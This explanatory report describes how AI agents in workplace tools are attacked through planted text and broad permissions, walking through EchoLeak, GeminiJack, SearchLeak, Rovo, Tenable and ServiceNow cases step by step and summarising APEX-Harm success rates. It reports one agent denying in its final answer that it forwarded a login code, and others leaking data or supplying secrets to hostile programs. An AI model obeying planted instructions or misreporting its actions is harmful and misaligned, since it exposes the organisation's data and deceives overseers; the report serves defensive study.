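# Security risks of AI agents that read and change shared workplace tools

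## How AI agents work inside documents, chat and other shared tools

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools to choose and carry out actions towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text and stops, an agent can search a mailbox, read what it finds, decide what to do next, and then send a reply or change a file. It often takes many steps before reporting back to the person who asked.

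Companies now use AI agents in shared workplace tools, meaning the document, chat, email, calendar, ticketing, customer-record and professional-networking systems in which several people can write. The security problem comes largely from this sharing. A customer who files a support ticket or a stranger who sends an email can write what the agent reads, and the agent can change records that whole departments rely on. In most large organisations, the chief information security officer (CISO) is accountable for this risk.

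By late 2026 the big office suites include agents as ordinary features. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork sends emails, schedules meetings, creates documents and posts in the chat program Teams, according to its *Application card* from Microsoft. Plugins extend it to other companies' tools, including those of Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira. Google's *Now available* (2025) introduced Workspace Studio, where employees can build agents by describing a chore in plain language. Those agents draw on Gmail, Drive and Sheets and can connect to Jira and to Salesforce, a customer-record system. The workplace chat service Slack lets other companies' AI products, such as Claude and Perplexity, search and post in its channels.

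### One request from start to finish

Suppose a support manager asks an agent in Slack to find out what the team agreed about a customer's late delivery, and to update the team's shared status page. (Slack's term for such a page is a canvas.)

The manager's message triggers this run, but a run can also start without a user present. Google's agents can start at a set time or when an email arrives (9to5Google, 2025), and Cowork can run a task on a recurring schedule.

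The next step is retrieval. The model's training didn't cover this delivery, so the agent's software has to fetch the relevant messages and files. Microsoft calls this step grounding and describes it, in Copilot, as a way of preparing the user's prompt. It lists emails, files, chats, meetings, the public web and the user's own attachments among Copilot's sources. In other designs, the model itself triggers a search once it is running.

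The software then assembles the model's input. Slack's published sample code for developers, for example, joins the developer's standing instructions, the earlier messages in the thread and the user's new message into a single string of text, with a short label before the first and last parts. It sends that string to the model along with the address of Slack's own set of tools.

The model outputs only text, which can include a request to use a tool. The request names the tool and supplies its inputs, such as a customer's name for a message search. Software around the model reads the request and makes the call through a connector, which lets an agent read or change another system. Slack checks that the agent has permission, runs the search and returns the messages. The software adds them to the model's input and runs the model again. On this second run, the model may request a full thread.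 On the third, it may request an update to the canvas. Once Slack saves the update, everyone who opens the page sees the agent's version.

The agent's configuration determines whether a person sees a change before it is made. Slack's sample sets approval of tool calls to "never", which is convenient for a demonstration but risky in regular use. Cowork pauses before it modifies files or sends, posts or schedules anything, and shows a preview that the user can approve or cancel. The user can also tell it to stop asking about that type of action for the rest of the conversation. Microsoft calls this approval system Cowork's primary safety mechanism, so safety depends heavily on busy employees reading the preview.

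### Why instructions and data arrive together

By the last pass of the loop, the model's input contains the developer's instructions, the manager's request and whatever people wrote in the channel. Ordinary software keeps commands separate from data. An email program can display the message "delete all your files" without deleting anything, because the program's commands are in its code and the message is only text to display.

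A language model has no such barrier between instructions and other text. It takes in one sequence of text and produces more, and its training has made it good at following instructions that appear in that sequence. Some model providers accept the standing instructions in a separate field, as Slack's second code sample, for Anthropic's models, shows. This labelling helps the model tell whose words are whose, but does not ensure that it always can. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project, which maintains a common standard for linking agents to tools, said in March 2026 that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those that an attacker has put in a web page, an email or a calendar event.

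Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text where an agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. The attack is indirect because the attacker never addresses the agent in a conversation. In the delivery example, someone with access to the channel could post a message meant for the agent, and the message would enter the model's input when the manager asked a harmless question. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* that anyone who can write a ticket comment, a chat message or a document can do this.

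An employee who asks an agent to work through the action items in an email wants it to follow instructions that somebody else wrote. Agents would be much less useful if, for security, they ignored every instruction they found in a document or message. The agent therefore has to judge which instructions the employee would endorse, and it can judge wrongly.

An attacker doesn't always need to give the agent an instruction. A planted record is a message, comment, file or field that someone writes to mislead an agent. It may contain only a false claim, such as that a customer reopened a closed ticket, so a filter that looks for commands would miss it.

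### Connectors, MCP and OAuth grants

Without a common standard, developers have to write a separate connector for each pairing of an agent and a tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives them a shared format. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification distinguishes hosts, clients and servers. A host is the application in which the model works, such as Claude. The host creates a separate client for each server it connects to, and each server provides the tools and data of a particular system. Slack, for example, runs a server that provides Slack's tools and data.

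The calls are short. An example in the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's notes on the July 2026 version of the standard names a tool ("search"), supplies a query ("otters") and identifies the application making the call. It does not record why the model chose that tool. Slack's server would receive the same kind of request whether the manager or a planted message prompted it, which is one reason the receiving system has trouble spotting an injection.

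MCP has spread quickly. The project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that downloads grew fourfold within the year. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated builds can fetch the same kit repeatedly. Honeycomb, a company that makes software-monitoring tools, reports that agents make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month, which is better evidence of actual use.

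A connector also needs permission. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification uses OAuth for this, an established standard for giving one application access to another. When the manager first connects the agent, Slack prompts the manager to authorise the application. Once the manager agrees, Slack issues a token, a secret string that the agent's software attaches to its later calls. This permission, often given with a single click, is called an OAuth grant, and it lets an application act in a user's account without the password.

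Permissions are divided into scopes. Slack has separate scopes for searching private channels, sending messages and changing canvases, so an administrator can allow an agent to read without allowing it to write. The scopes are fairly coarse, though. The one for sending messages covers every type of conversation, from a direct message to a large public channel.

Slack refuses any call that falls outside the granted scopes, whereas the labels that MCP servers can put on their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive", are only hints. The Model Context Protocol project warns that a server can falsely describe a tool as read-only and use it to delete files.

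Permission can also outlast the task for which the user gave it. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body concerned with standards for agents, notes that agents may keep working long after the user's first interaction. Refresh tokens make this possible by letting the software get new access tokens without asking the user again, so an employee may forget having approved access that is still active.

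### Acting as the user, or with an account of its own

In the Slack example, the agent uses the manager's token. This is delegated access, in which the agent acts with a particular user's permissions instead of its own. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* explains that in Microsoft's products, the agent exchanges the user's token for one that lets it act as the user. The agent cannot open anything the user cannot open, but a senior manager has broad access, and most of it has nothing to do with late deliveries.

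The alternative is to give the agent its own account. Under Agent 365, which Microsoft was still offering as a preview in May 2026, an agent can have its own mailbox, file storage and place in the organisation chart, and colleagues can mention it in a document as they would a person. It has no password and cannot pass the usual second login check, so it signs in through the credentials of the software behind it. In Microsoft's example, employees email purchase requests to a procurement agent, which consults the finance systems and replies under its own name with an approval or an escalation. Microsoft also allows an agent to work as an application, without a user account.

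An agent with its own account does not inherit access to everything one employee can see, but it may reveal one employee's information to another. Microsoft describes delegated access, in which the agent uses an employee's permissions, as lasting for the request, and an agent's own access as persistent and accumulative. Any employee can forward an email to the agent, which may later use it to answer somebody else. Without further safeguards, anyone who can talk to the agent may receive answers based on everything it can open. A company's choice between the two arrangements therefore partly determines whose information is at risk.

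### What there is to protect, and from whom

Security specialists sort harm by the property of the data or system that it damages. Confidentiality means only people with a right to the information can read it. An agent breaches confidentiality if it quotes an internal risk score to a customer. Integrity means the data is correct and only authorised changes have been made to it. An agent that marks the wrong invoice as paid damages integrity, even if every login was legitimate. Availability means people can use their data and systems when they need them. An agent damages availability if it empties a shared folder or floods a ticket queue.

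A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can put something in or get something out. For an agent, this includes every channel, inbox, ticket and document it might read, and every place it can write to. Adding a connector enlarges the attack surface, sometimes by more than the connector alone would suggest. An email search tool does little harm by itself, but it becomes dangerous in a session that also has a tool for posting to the web. Slack therefore advises developers to think carefully before using its server alongside others.

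A threat model is a description of who might attack, what they can reach, what they want and which defences stand in the way. It helps to show which points on that surface matter most. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested agents on finance, law and consulting tasks in simulated workplaces with 115 to 328 files per task, along with email, chat and a calendar. In one scenario, the attacker is a colleague who can create files in shared folders and has picked up three or four key words of the victim's request from everyday office talk. The colleague wants a confidential valuation but has no access to the victim's accounts. The attacker therefore has to get the agent to steal it, since the agent has that access and may also produce the valuation.

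Sadon and colleagues start from a broader model, in which a company's agent can read and change data in every system and no person reviews its actions beforehand. Harm can come from a planted comment, an employee who pushes for something that policy forbids, or an agent that reports a change the system refused. This is probably the better starting point for a CISO, since a model that lists only attackers would leave out some of the most likely accidents.

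In a workplace of several hundred files, an agent may never open the one that an attacker planted. Yang and colleagues therefore measure both the exposure rate, which is the share of test runs in which the agent read the attacker's text, and the attack success rate, which is the share in which it did what the attacker wanted. If an agent reads a planted file in 40 of 100 runs and obeys it in 20, the attack success rate is only 20%, but the agent obeyed in half of the runs in which it read the text. A low attack success rate can mean either that the model resists such text or that the agent didn't read it. In the second case, the protection disappears once an attacker learns where the agent looks.

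### What changes as an agent gains access

The same model can pose a modest or serious risk, depending on what the company lets it do. The table shows the powers an assistant might gain, step by step, and the harm each step adds.

| Access | Example in late 2026 | New harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Copilot Chat answers a question from emails and files | An employee acts on a false or distorted answer |
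| Reading and sending | An agent searches Slack and posts messages | Private information reaches the wrong people, or a false message goes out in an employee's name |
| Reading and editing | Copilot Cowork changes files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store | Colleagues and other agents rely on a wrong record, or lose the correct one |
| Acting unprompted | A Google Workspace Studio agent starts when an email arrives | An outsider can set off a run, and mistakes can repeat before anyone notices |

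Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* similarly distinguishes the first row from the later ones: Copilot Chat drafts, summarises and answers, while Cowork takes action across applications. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an assistant that searches the web sends its query outside the company, and that query can contain private information.

A misled agent can leak private data when it sends messages. The programmer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Many useful office agents have all three, because any agent that reads and replies to company mail has them.

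Editing mainly threatens the integrity of data, but it can also leak information. An agent can disclose a confidential figure without sending a message by copying it into a folder or calendar that an attacker can open, and Yang and colleagues test for this. Product limits give only partial protection. For example, Cowork cannot delete files in SharePoint or in OneDrive, Microsoft's personal file storage, but a careless edit can still remove an important paragraph.

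With the last step, the person who would have noticed something odd may no longer be watching. Microsoft is gradually moving in this direction. Its *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) announced proactive task recommendations in November. The company says Cowork takes no autonomous action without a user's direction or approval. A scheduled task meets that condition, but an employee who schedules a Monday inbox summary gives the direction before the messages the agent will read have arrived.

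## How text written by others becomes an instruction to the agent

An attack through content succeeds only if the agent reads the attacker's text and then obeys it.

Whether the agent reads the text depends mostly on the system around the model, which determines who can write in the places the agent searches and how the search chooses what to fetch. Whether the agent follows the text depends more on the model's training and on how ordinary the request looks. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a review of 36 studies and incidents, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) treat these as separate stages. They point out that an attacker can sometimes skip "jailbreaking", their label for techniques that make a model do something it would normally refuse. If the requested action is something the agent does every day, getting the agent to read the text may be enough. Office work is full of such requests,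 such as forwarding a file, which is nearly always harmless but occasionally leaks data.

Much of the ingenuity in the cases below went into getting the stolen data out of the company.

### EchoLeak, step by step

In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that it named EchoLeak. Its own account is Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, calls the attack the first real-world zero-click prompt injection against an AI product in commercial use.

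The attack started with an email from outside the company. Only employees could use Copilot, but Copilot searched their mailboxes, and anyone can send an employee an email.

Microsoft used a classifier, a separate model trained to spot injected instructions, to keep emails containing them away from Copilot. The researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if they were for the recipient and not mentioning AI, which made the email look like ordinary office correspondence.

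The email then had to get into the model's input. Copilot fetches only material that seems relevant to the user's question. The researchers didn't know exactly how its search worked, but they assumed that, like many such systems, it splits long texts into pieces and fetches the pieces closest in meaning to the question. They therefore wrote a long email that touched on many common office subjects, so that a question about any of them could lead Copilot to fetch it.

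Once Copilot fetched the email, the instructions directed it to find the most sensitive information in its input and add it to a web address the attacker controlled. That input could include the earlier conversation and any files or messages Copilot had fetched. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted outsider makes the model use data the outsider has no right to see.

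A web server normally records the full address of each request, so an attacker who runs the server can read any data the address contains. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. Because a link works only if somebody clicks it, the researchers had Copilot produce an image, which browsers fetch automatically. Copilot's web page accepted images only from approved sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any address on request. The browser therefore sent the data to Teams, which passed it to the attacker.

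The researchers also got Copilot to leave the email out of the sources it cited, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect anything.

Aim Labs described EchoLeak as "zero-click" because the employee didn't need to open the email or follow a link. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to fetch the email, but this is not much of a barrier for someone who uses Copilot every day.

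Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it and customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Ravia adds that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so its broader claims call for some caution, but Microsoft confirmed the flaw itself.

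### Later attacks on Google, Microsoft and Atlassian assistants

Over the next fourteen months, security companies published similar attacks on Google's corporate assistant, on Copilot again, and on Rovo, the assistant that Atlassian builds into Jira and its document system, Confluence. Two companies found different ways to attack Rovo.

| Attack and publication date | Who could supply the text | What the victim had to do | How data left | Fix |
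|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Anyone who could email the victim | Ask Copilot a related question | Image request, passed on by Teams | Microsoft fixed it in May 2025 |
| GeminiJack, December 2025 | Anyone who could share a document or send an email or calendar invitation | Run a routine search | Image request | Google fixed it before publication |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Anyone who could send the victim a link | Click the link | Image request, passed on by Bing | Microsoft fixed it before publication |
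| Rovo through a link, August 2026 | Anyone who could send the victim a link | Click the link while signed in | Rovo fetched an address containing the data | Atlassian fixed it on 8 July 2026 |
| Rovo through content, August 2026 | Anyone whose file or ticket Rovo might read | Make an ordinary request involving that content | Rovo opened an address containing the data | Unfixed on 5 August 2026, with no later fix confirmed |

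GeminiJack is the attack most similar to EchoLeak. Noma Security found the flaw in June 2025 in Gemini Enterprise and in Vertex AI Search, a Google platform for building search tools, and told Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* explains that the attacker planted text in a document, email or invitation, and an employee's routine search triggered the attack. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* quotes Noma's description of the flaw as "an architectural weakness". That description seems right for the general problem, since an assistant that searches everything an employee can open also searches what strangers have sent, though Google could still close this particular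 route.

Copilot's enterprise search page accepts a query written into a link. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) shows that Copilot treated this query as instructions, so an attacker could write them into a link and send it to an employee by email or chat. When the employee clicked the link, Copilot received the attacker's text as if the employee had written it. The attack therefore did not depend on Copilot fetching the right email out of thousands. Labelling text by its source would not have helped much, because the attacker's text would have been labelled as the user's.

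The click gives the employee a chance to refuse, but probably not a good one. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so ordinary checks for suspicious links wouldn't have blocked it. After the click, Copilot searched the employee's mailbox and put what it found into an image address. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished its answer. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as it arrived, had already requested the image. That request went to Bing, which was on the page's list of approved sites, and Bing's image search then contacted the attacker's server. In the demonstration, the stolen item was an email's subject line, which can be serious if it contains a login code. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it as CVE-2026-42824.

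Varonis then found much the same weakness in Rovo. Its *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a link that places a ready-made request in Rovo's chat, with no warning that the request came from outside. Rovo can connect to more than 50 other platforms, including Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365, so the attacker's request could reach beyond Atlassian's own products. In tests, the attack retrieved a private API key (a password that one program uses to access another) from Confluence, according to The Hacker News (2026). Atlassian paid a $6,000 reward for reporting the weakness.

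The other Rovo attack, demonstrated in PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, uses instructions hidden in a document. A user uploads the document and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as requested, but then adds the contents to the attacker's web address and opens it. A user who returns to the chat later sees sensible suggestions about the tickets and no trace of the theft. PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, but that stretches the term because the victim has to upload the file or otherwise lead Rovo to the malicious text. The Hacker News points out that it is more accurate to say only that Rovo sent the data without asking for separate approval.

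PromptArmor also found that the attack still worked after an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation. The setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but left it a tool for opening web addresses. Nobody else has publicly reproduced this result. If it is correct, an administrator could reasonably have believed that the setting prevented data from leaving this way when it didn't. *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?*, on Atlassian's community site, had earlier answered "No", on the grounds that Rovo filters and scans files before the model sees them. PromptArmor's demonstration is good evidence that this answer was too confident.

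PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026, received a case number two days later, and published on 5 August after sending two more messages. The Hacker News couldn't establish whether Atlassian's July fix for the link attack also affected this one. Neither Rovo disclosure reports that anyone has used the technique against a real organisation.

An agent can also leak data through the shared tool itself, without using a web address. In June 2025, Willison (2025) discussed a demonstration against Atlassian's MCP server in which an outsider submits a support ticket containing instructions, and an employee later uses an AI agent to handle it. The agent acts with the employee's access and can copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. Blocking every outside website would not prevent this, because customers are supposed to be able to read their own tickets.

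### How often agents read and obey planted text

These disclosures show that an attack can work, but not how often. The best available numbers for agents doing long office tasks come from APEX-Harm, an October 2026 test by Yang and colleagues set in simulated finance, law and consulting workplaces. They built 180 attacks around 15 tasks and ran each attack once against each of 12 models, for 2,160 runs in all. They did most of the scoring with fixed rules, such as whether an email had reached the attacker's address, and used a language model to judge the cases the rules couldn't settle.

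The attacks fall into six categories:

- **Planted text.** The attacker puts instructions in a file, email, chat message or calendar event.
- **Planted program.** The attacker adds a harmful program and a text file telling the agent to run it.
- **Text inserted during the task.** A hidden program watches which files the agent opens and swaps in altered copies.
- **Program inserted during the task.** The hidden program also supplies a harmful program for the agent to run.
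- **Replaced helper.** The user asks the agent to run a particular program, which the attacker has secretly replaced.
- **Supplied helper.** The user asks the agent to run a general-purpose program that came from the attacker.

The table gives the averages across the 12 models. The last column is the attack success rate divided by the exposure rate, which estimates how often an agent obeyed the text once it had read it.

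| Attack | Exposure rate | Attack success rate | Success once read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | 89% | 23% | 26% |
| Planted program | 88% | 29% | 33% |
| Text inserted during the task | 62% | 17% | 27% |
| Program inserted, no permission to follow files | 49% | 20% | 41% |
| Program inserted, with that permission | 58% | 25% | 43% |
| Replaced helper, runs by itself | Not applicable | 84% | Not applicable |
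| Replaced helper, needs information from the agent | Not applicable | 81% | Not applicable |
| Supplied helper | Not applicable | 73% | Not applicable |

For planted text, dividing 23% by 89% gives about 26%. With exposure at 89%, the size of the workspace gave almost no protection in this test. Agents look for files that seem relevant, and the attacker had named the planted files after keywords from the user's request.

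In a smaller comparison of four models, exposure stayed between 70% and 100% even when the attacker didn't know those keywords. Hiding the text inside an existing file was less effective than adding a new file, even though the attacker chose a file that the agent had opened in an earlier run. For GPT-5.6 Terra, exposure was 85% with a new file and between 20% and 45% with an existing one.

Individual models varied widely around the averages. Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash never carried out the planted-text attacks, although they read the text in 80% to 100% of runs. GLM 5.3 Flash carried them out in 67% of runs. Within the Gemini Flash family, the attack success rate fell with each newer version, from 50% for 3.6 to 37% for 3.7 and zero for 3.8. For this kind of attack, a company's choice of model may matter more than any detail of its workspace.

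GPT-5.6 Luna also looked safer than it was because it rarely read the attacker's text. When the attacker inserted text during the task, the attack succeeded in 13% of runs with Luna and 17% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. But Luna read the text in only 13% of its runs, so it apparently followed the instructions every time it read them. Gemini read the text in 87% of its runs and followed the instructions in about a fifth of those. Luna also had by far the lowest task scores, so it most likely missed the text because it explored less of the workspace.

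### Programs that the user asked the agent to run

Attacks succeed much more often when the user has asked the agent to run the harmful program. GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5 both resisted every attack in the first four categories, but GPT-6 Astra ran the self-contained replaced helpers in all 15 of its runs, and these helpers succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 80% of runs. Opus 5 was the only model with low attack success rates throughout, at 13% and 27% for the two kinds of replaced helper and 3% for supplied ones. Over all 180 attacks, the average success rate was 8% against Opus 5, 20% against Sonnet 5, the next best, and 58% against Gemini 3.6 Flash, the worst.

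These results measure something different from the planted-text results, because here the user points the agent to the attacker's program and asks the agent to run it. A new employee would probably run the program too if a manager asked. The agent fails by treating permission to run a program as permission for everything the program does. This failure is still realistic, since colleagues share scripts and seldom read them.

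Agents resisted the attack best when they could read the program's code. With supplied helpers, Kimi K3 carried out the attack in two of five runs when the program was readable Python, and in four or five of five when it was compiled and hard to inspect. Some agents checked too late. Opus 5 once ran a helper and inspected it in the same step, so its warning came after the damage. In another run, Sonnet 5 ran the program, later read the code and warned the user, and then denied in its final answer that it had forwarded a login code, although the forwarded email was in the mailbox.

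In other cases the program stopped and required more information, such as the user's complete request or the email containing a login code. Several agents treated this as a technical error, found the missing item and supplied it.

An employee who checked only the finished work would often have missed the attack. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average task score, 0.877 out of 1, yet attacks on it succeeded 33% of the time. A correct valuation or legal memo is therefore poor evidence that the agent did only what it was asked to do.

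### Leaks to colleagues

Yang and colleagues also compared leaks to outsiders with leaks to unauthorised colleagues through shared folders and calendars, using three models and both kinds of text attack. Their results add up to 17 successes in 84 runs (20%) for leaks to outsiders and 79 in 96 (82%) for internal leaks. The models read the hostile text about equally often, in 93% and 92% of runs, so nearly all of the difference comes from how often they obeyed it.

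The difference between leaking to outsiders and leaking to colleagues was starkest in DeepSeek V4 Flash. With planted text, the model leaked to an outsider in 1 of 14 runs and to a colleague in 15 of 16. Its recorded reasoning may explain the difference. It labeled a request to email the user's instructions to an outside address a data theft risk and rejected it, but labeled saving a client code to a shared folder a harmless file operation.

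The recipient may not fully explain the gap between outsiders and colleagues. The outside attacks used email, chat and web addresses, while the internal ones mostly had the agent save a file, which may look harmless regardless of who can read it. Some of the internal items, such as the client's country, were also less obviously secret. The figures come from separate runs that don't match the main results. DeepSeek's overall success rate for planted text was 53% in these runs and 27% in the main results. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap appeared for all three models and both attacks. It matters in companies where colleagues aren't supposed to see everything, such as banks and law firms that must keep client teams apart.

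### How far the numbers can be trusted

The test covers 15 tasks in three professions, with synthetic secrets and attacks written in advance. Each model faced each attack once, so the variation between runs is unknown. This uncertainty matters most for models that never failed. A model that resists 30 out of 30 attacks could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10%, if the runs can be treated as independent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might reveal differences between models that now look equally safe.

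The models also ran with different settings, with Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 at maximum reasoning effort and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort. This may explain some of the gap between them, so the ranking is not a fair comparison of the products. Two of the categories also assume that the attacker already has a program running on the company's shared storage, which is much more access than an outsider with an email account has.

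A real attacker, however, can study a refusal and rewrite the text, as the EchoLeak researchers did each time they found that a way of sending data out was blocked. The test's attackers didn't do this. Its success rates could therefore understate how often a determined attacker would succeed and overstate it for an opportunist who sends the same email to a thousand companies.

### From one document to many

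A small risk per document grows quickly when an agent reads many of them. Suppose that an agent reads 500 documents that all contain hostile text, and that it has a 1% chance of obeying the text in each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it obeys none of them is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%, so the chance that it obeys at least once is about 99.3%. That chance passes 50% at the 69th document.

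Most companies will have hostile text in very few of their documents. If one document in 10,000 contained hostile text and the agent obeyed it 26% of the time, the chance of at least one successful attack over 500 documents would be about 1.3%. Large companies' agents read far more than that, and over 100,000 documents the chance would be about 93%. The one-in-10,000 figure is only an illustration, since there is no good estimate of the real share.

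The calculation also assumes that the attack in each document succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is often wrong. Suppose the 1% is an average over 100 attack texts, one of which always works while the others never do. An attacker who picks a text at random and copies it into 500 documents has a 1% chance of success, rather than 99.3%, because the copies all succeed or fail together. An attacker who can test the texts beforehand on the same product will find the one that works and need only one document.

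Differences between models have a similar effect. At the average success rate of 23% for planted text, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 73% of the time. Calculating this separately for each of the 12 models and then averaging gives about 54%, because five attempts nearly always include a success against some models and never do against others. A company that uses only one model faces that model's risk rather than the average.

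Brodt and colleagues note that a single poisoned item can affect everyone whose agent retrieves it. If an attacker gets an effective malicious instruction into a popular onboarding guide, every new employee who asks an agent about the guide may set off the same attack in the same week.

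## How attackers get an agent to change records

Most of the attacks described so far steal data, so the attacker needs a way to get it out of the company. An attacker who wants to change a record doesn't, because the damage happens inside the company's own systems. If the agent has write access, meaning permission to create, change, send or delete, the attacker can try to make it replace a price or an account number.

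Many companies run data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material in outgoing email, uploads and web traffic. This software doesn't detect an agent's edit to a customer record, because no data leaves the company. The edit also looks normal in the system that holds the record, since editing records may well be the agent's job.

An attacker can also succeed without getting an answer from the agent. Changing a price works if somebody relies on the new price later. A clerk may copy it onto an invoice, or accounting software may add it to a total, and neither is likely to check where it came from. The wrong price stays in the record until someone finds and reverses it, even after the flaw in the agent is fixed.

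Changing records takes more planning than stealing them. To profit from a false record, an attacker has to pick a field that matters and a value that nobody will question, while a thief can take whatever the agent finds and sort through it afterwards.

### Tenable's free holiday

In a test described in *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), researchers at the security company Tenable built a travel-booking agent and then got it to give them a free trip. They built the agent with Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that lets employees create agents without writing code.

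The researchers put invented bookings, with customers' names and card details, into SharePoint. They gave the agent separate actions for creating, looking up and updating bookings, and a price list for extras such as a spa day. The agent also had instructions to verify a customer's identity before disclosing or changing anything, according to Mexico Business News' *No-Code AI Agents Vulnerable to Data Theft, Fraud*.

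The researchers then chatted with the agent as a customer would. It refused to list its actions when they first asked, but gave a full list when they rephrased the question. They asked for bookings 23 to 25 and received the card details for all three. They had chosen a lookup action that fetches one booking at a time, expecting this to limit each customer to a single record, but the agent ran it three times.

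Finally, they told the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, and it did. The agent needed permission to update bookings so that customers could change their travel dates or the number of guests, but the same permission covered the price field. SharePoint accepted the change because the request was valid and came from software with the right to edit that booking. The rule about checking identity was only text in the model's input, so nothing enforced it once the model failed to follow it.

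The attacker in this test typed directly to the agent, so the attack was not an indirect prompt injection. But the agent's permission would be just as broad if the instruction came from a planted record.

Tenable built the agent it attacked, and a more careful builder would not have kept card details where a customer could reach them by guessing a booking number. The test therefore doesn't show how many real agents have the same weakness. It also revealed no flaw in Copilot Studio's code. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributes the problem to broad update permissions and how the agent interprets instructions. Still, a careless setup is an easy mistake to make. Microsoft designed the product for non-technical staff, and according to SecurityBrief US, Tenable warned that these users may not see which fields their agents can change.

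### Permissions for single fields

A permission can cover a whole system, one table, one record or one field within a record. Tenable recommends limiting an agent's write access to the fields it needs, even if the company has to restructure or split its data stores.

The simplest change for the travel agent would be to replace the general update action with one that accepts only a booking number, new dates and a number of guests. The model could still output a request to change the price, but the action would have no field for it. Alternatively, the company could move prices to a separate list that the agent can read but not edit. Ordinary software would then calculate the total from that list, the dates and the number of guests, so a customer could not lower the price by persuading the agent.

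Limiting the values an agent can enter also helps. A rule that rejects any price below the list price would have stopped the $0 booking, whatever the agent had permission to edit.

Field permissions are not enough, because an agent that can change only dates can still change them on the wrong customer's booking. The system also has to check which records each customer may open. Some fields that look harmless can also be exploited. If the number of guests determines the price, a customer who can set it to zero may get a free holiday.

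### A weak agent that recruits a stronger one

Restricting one agent may not be enough if it can pass tasks to another. AppOmni, which sells security software for business applications, demonstrated this in November 2025 on ServiceNow, a platform many companies use for IT support tickets. ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can find each other and divide a task among themselves even if nobody has put them in the same workflow.

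AppOmni's researcher, Aaron Costello, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One reads support tickets and categorises them. The other can read, create and update records across a large family of tables. Costello also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but couldn't read anybody else's. The attack then went as follows:

1. The ordinary user filed a ticket with instructions in its description field. They directed any agent reading the ticket to copy the description of another, restricted ticket into this one, and to find a more capable agent if necessary.
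2. The administrator used the categorising agent on the new ticket, which is a routine thing to do.
3. The categorising agent read the description and took the instructions as part of its task.
4. A background component called the Orchestrator, which matches tasks to agents, found the record-management agent.
5. That agent read the restricted ticket and copied its contents into the ordinary user's ticket. It could do so because it was working with the administrator's permissions.
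6. The ordinary user opened the ticket and read the confidential text.

The data leaked through the change to the record, much as in the Atlassian support-ticket demonstration that Willison discussed. In other tests, Costello used more complex instructions to get an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role. That role is probably the most valuable record an attacker could change, since it gives access to the rest. Where the system could send email, Costello also sent data outside the company. AppOmni's summary lists creating, reading, updating and deleting records among the possible results, although the example it describes in detail involves only reading and updating. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests.

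Someone with few permissions can get a trusted agent to do what they cannot do themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK call this a "confused deputy". The Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses. The attacker can then modify contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Discovery is delayed because the changes look like the trusted agent's normal work in the audit log.

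### The settings behind the ServiceNow attack

Three defaults made the recruitment possible. Both models that customers could choose supported agent discovery, agents on the same channel automatically joined the same team, and each agent became discoverable when someone published it. The attack also needed the agents' tools to run without approval. The table lists these settings and AppOmni's advice.

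| Setting | State in AppOmni's account | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Model supports agent discovery | Yes, for both available models | If the company uses such a model, divide the agents into teams |
| Team membership | Shared by default on the same channel | Give each team only the agents that one task needs |
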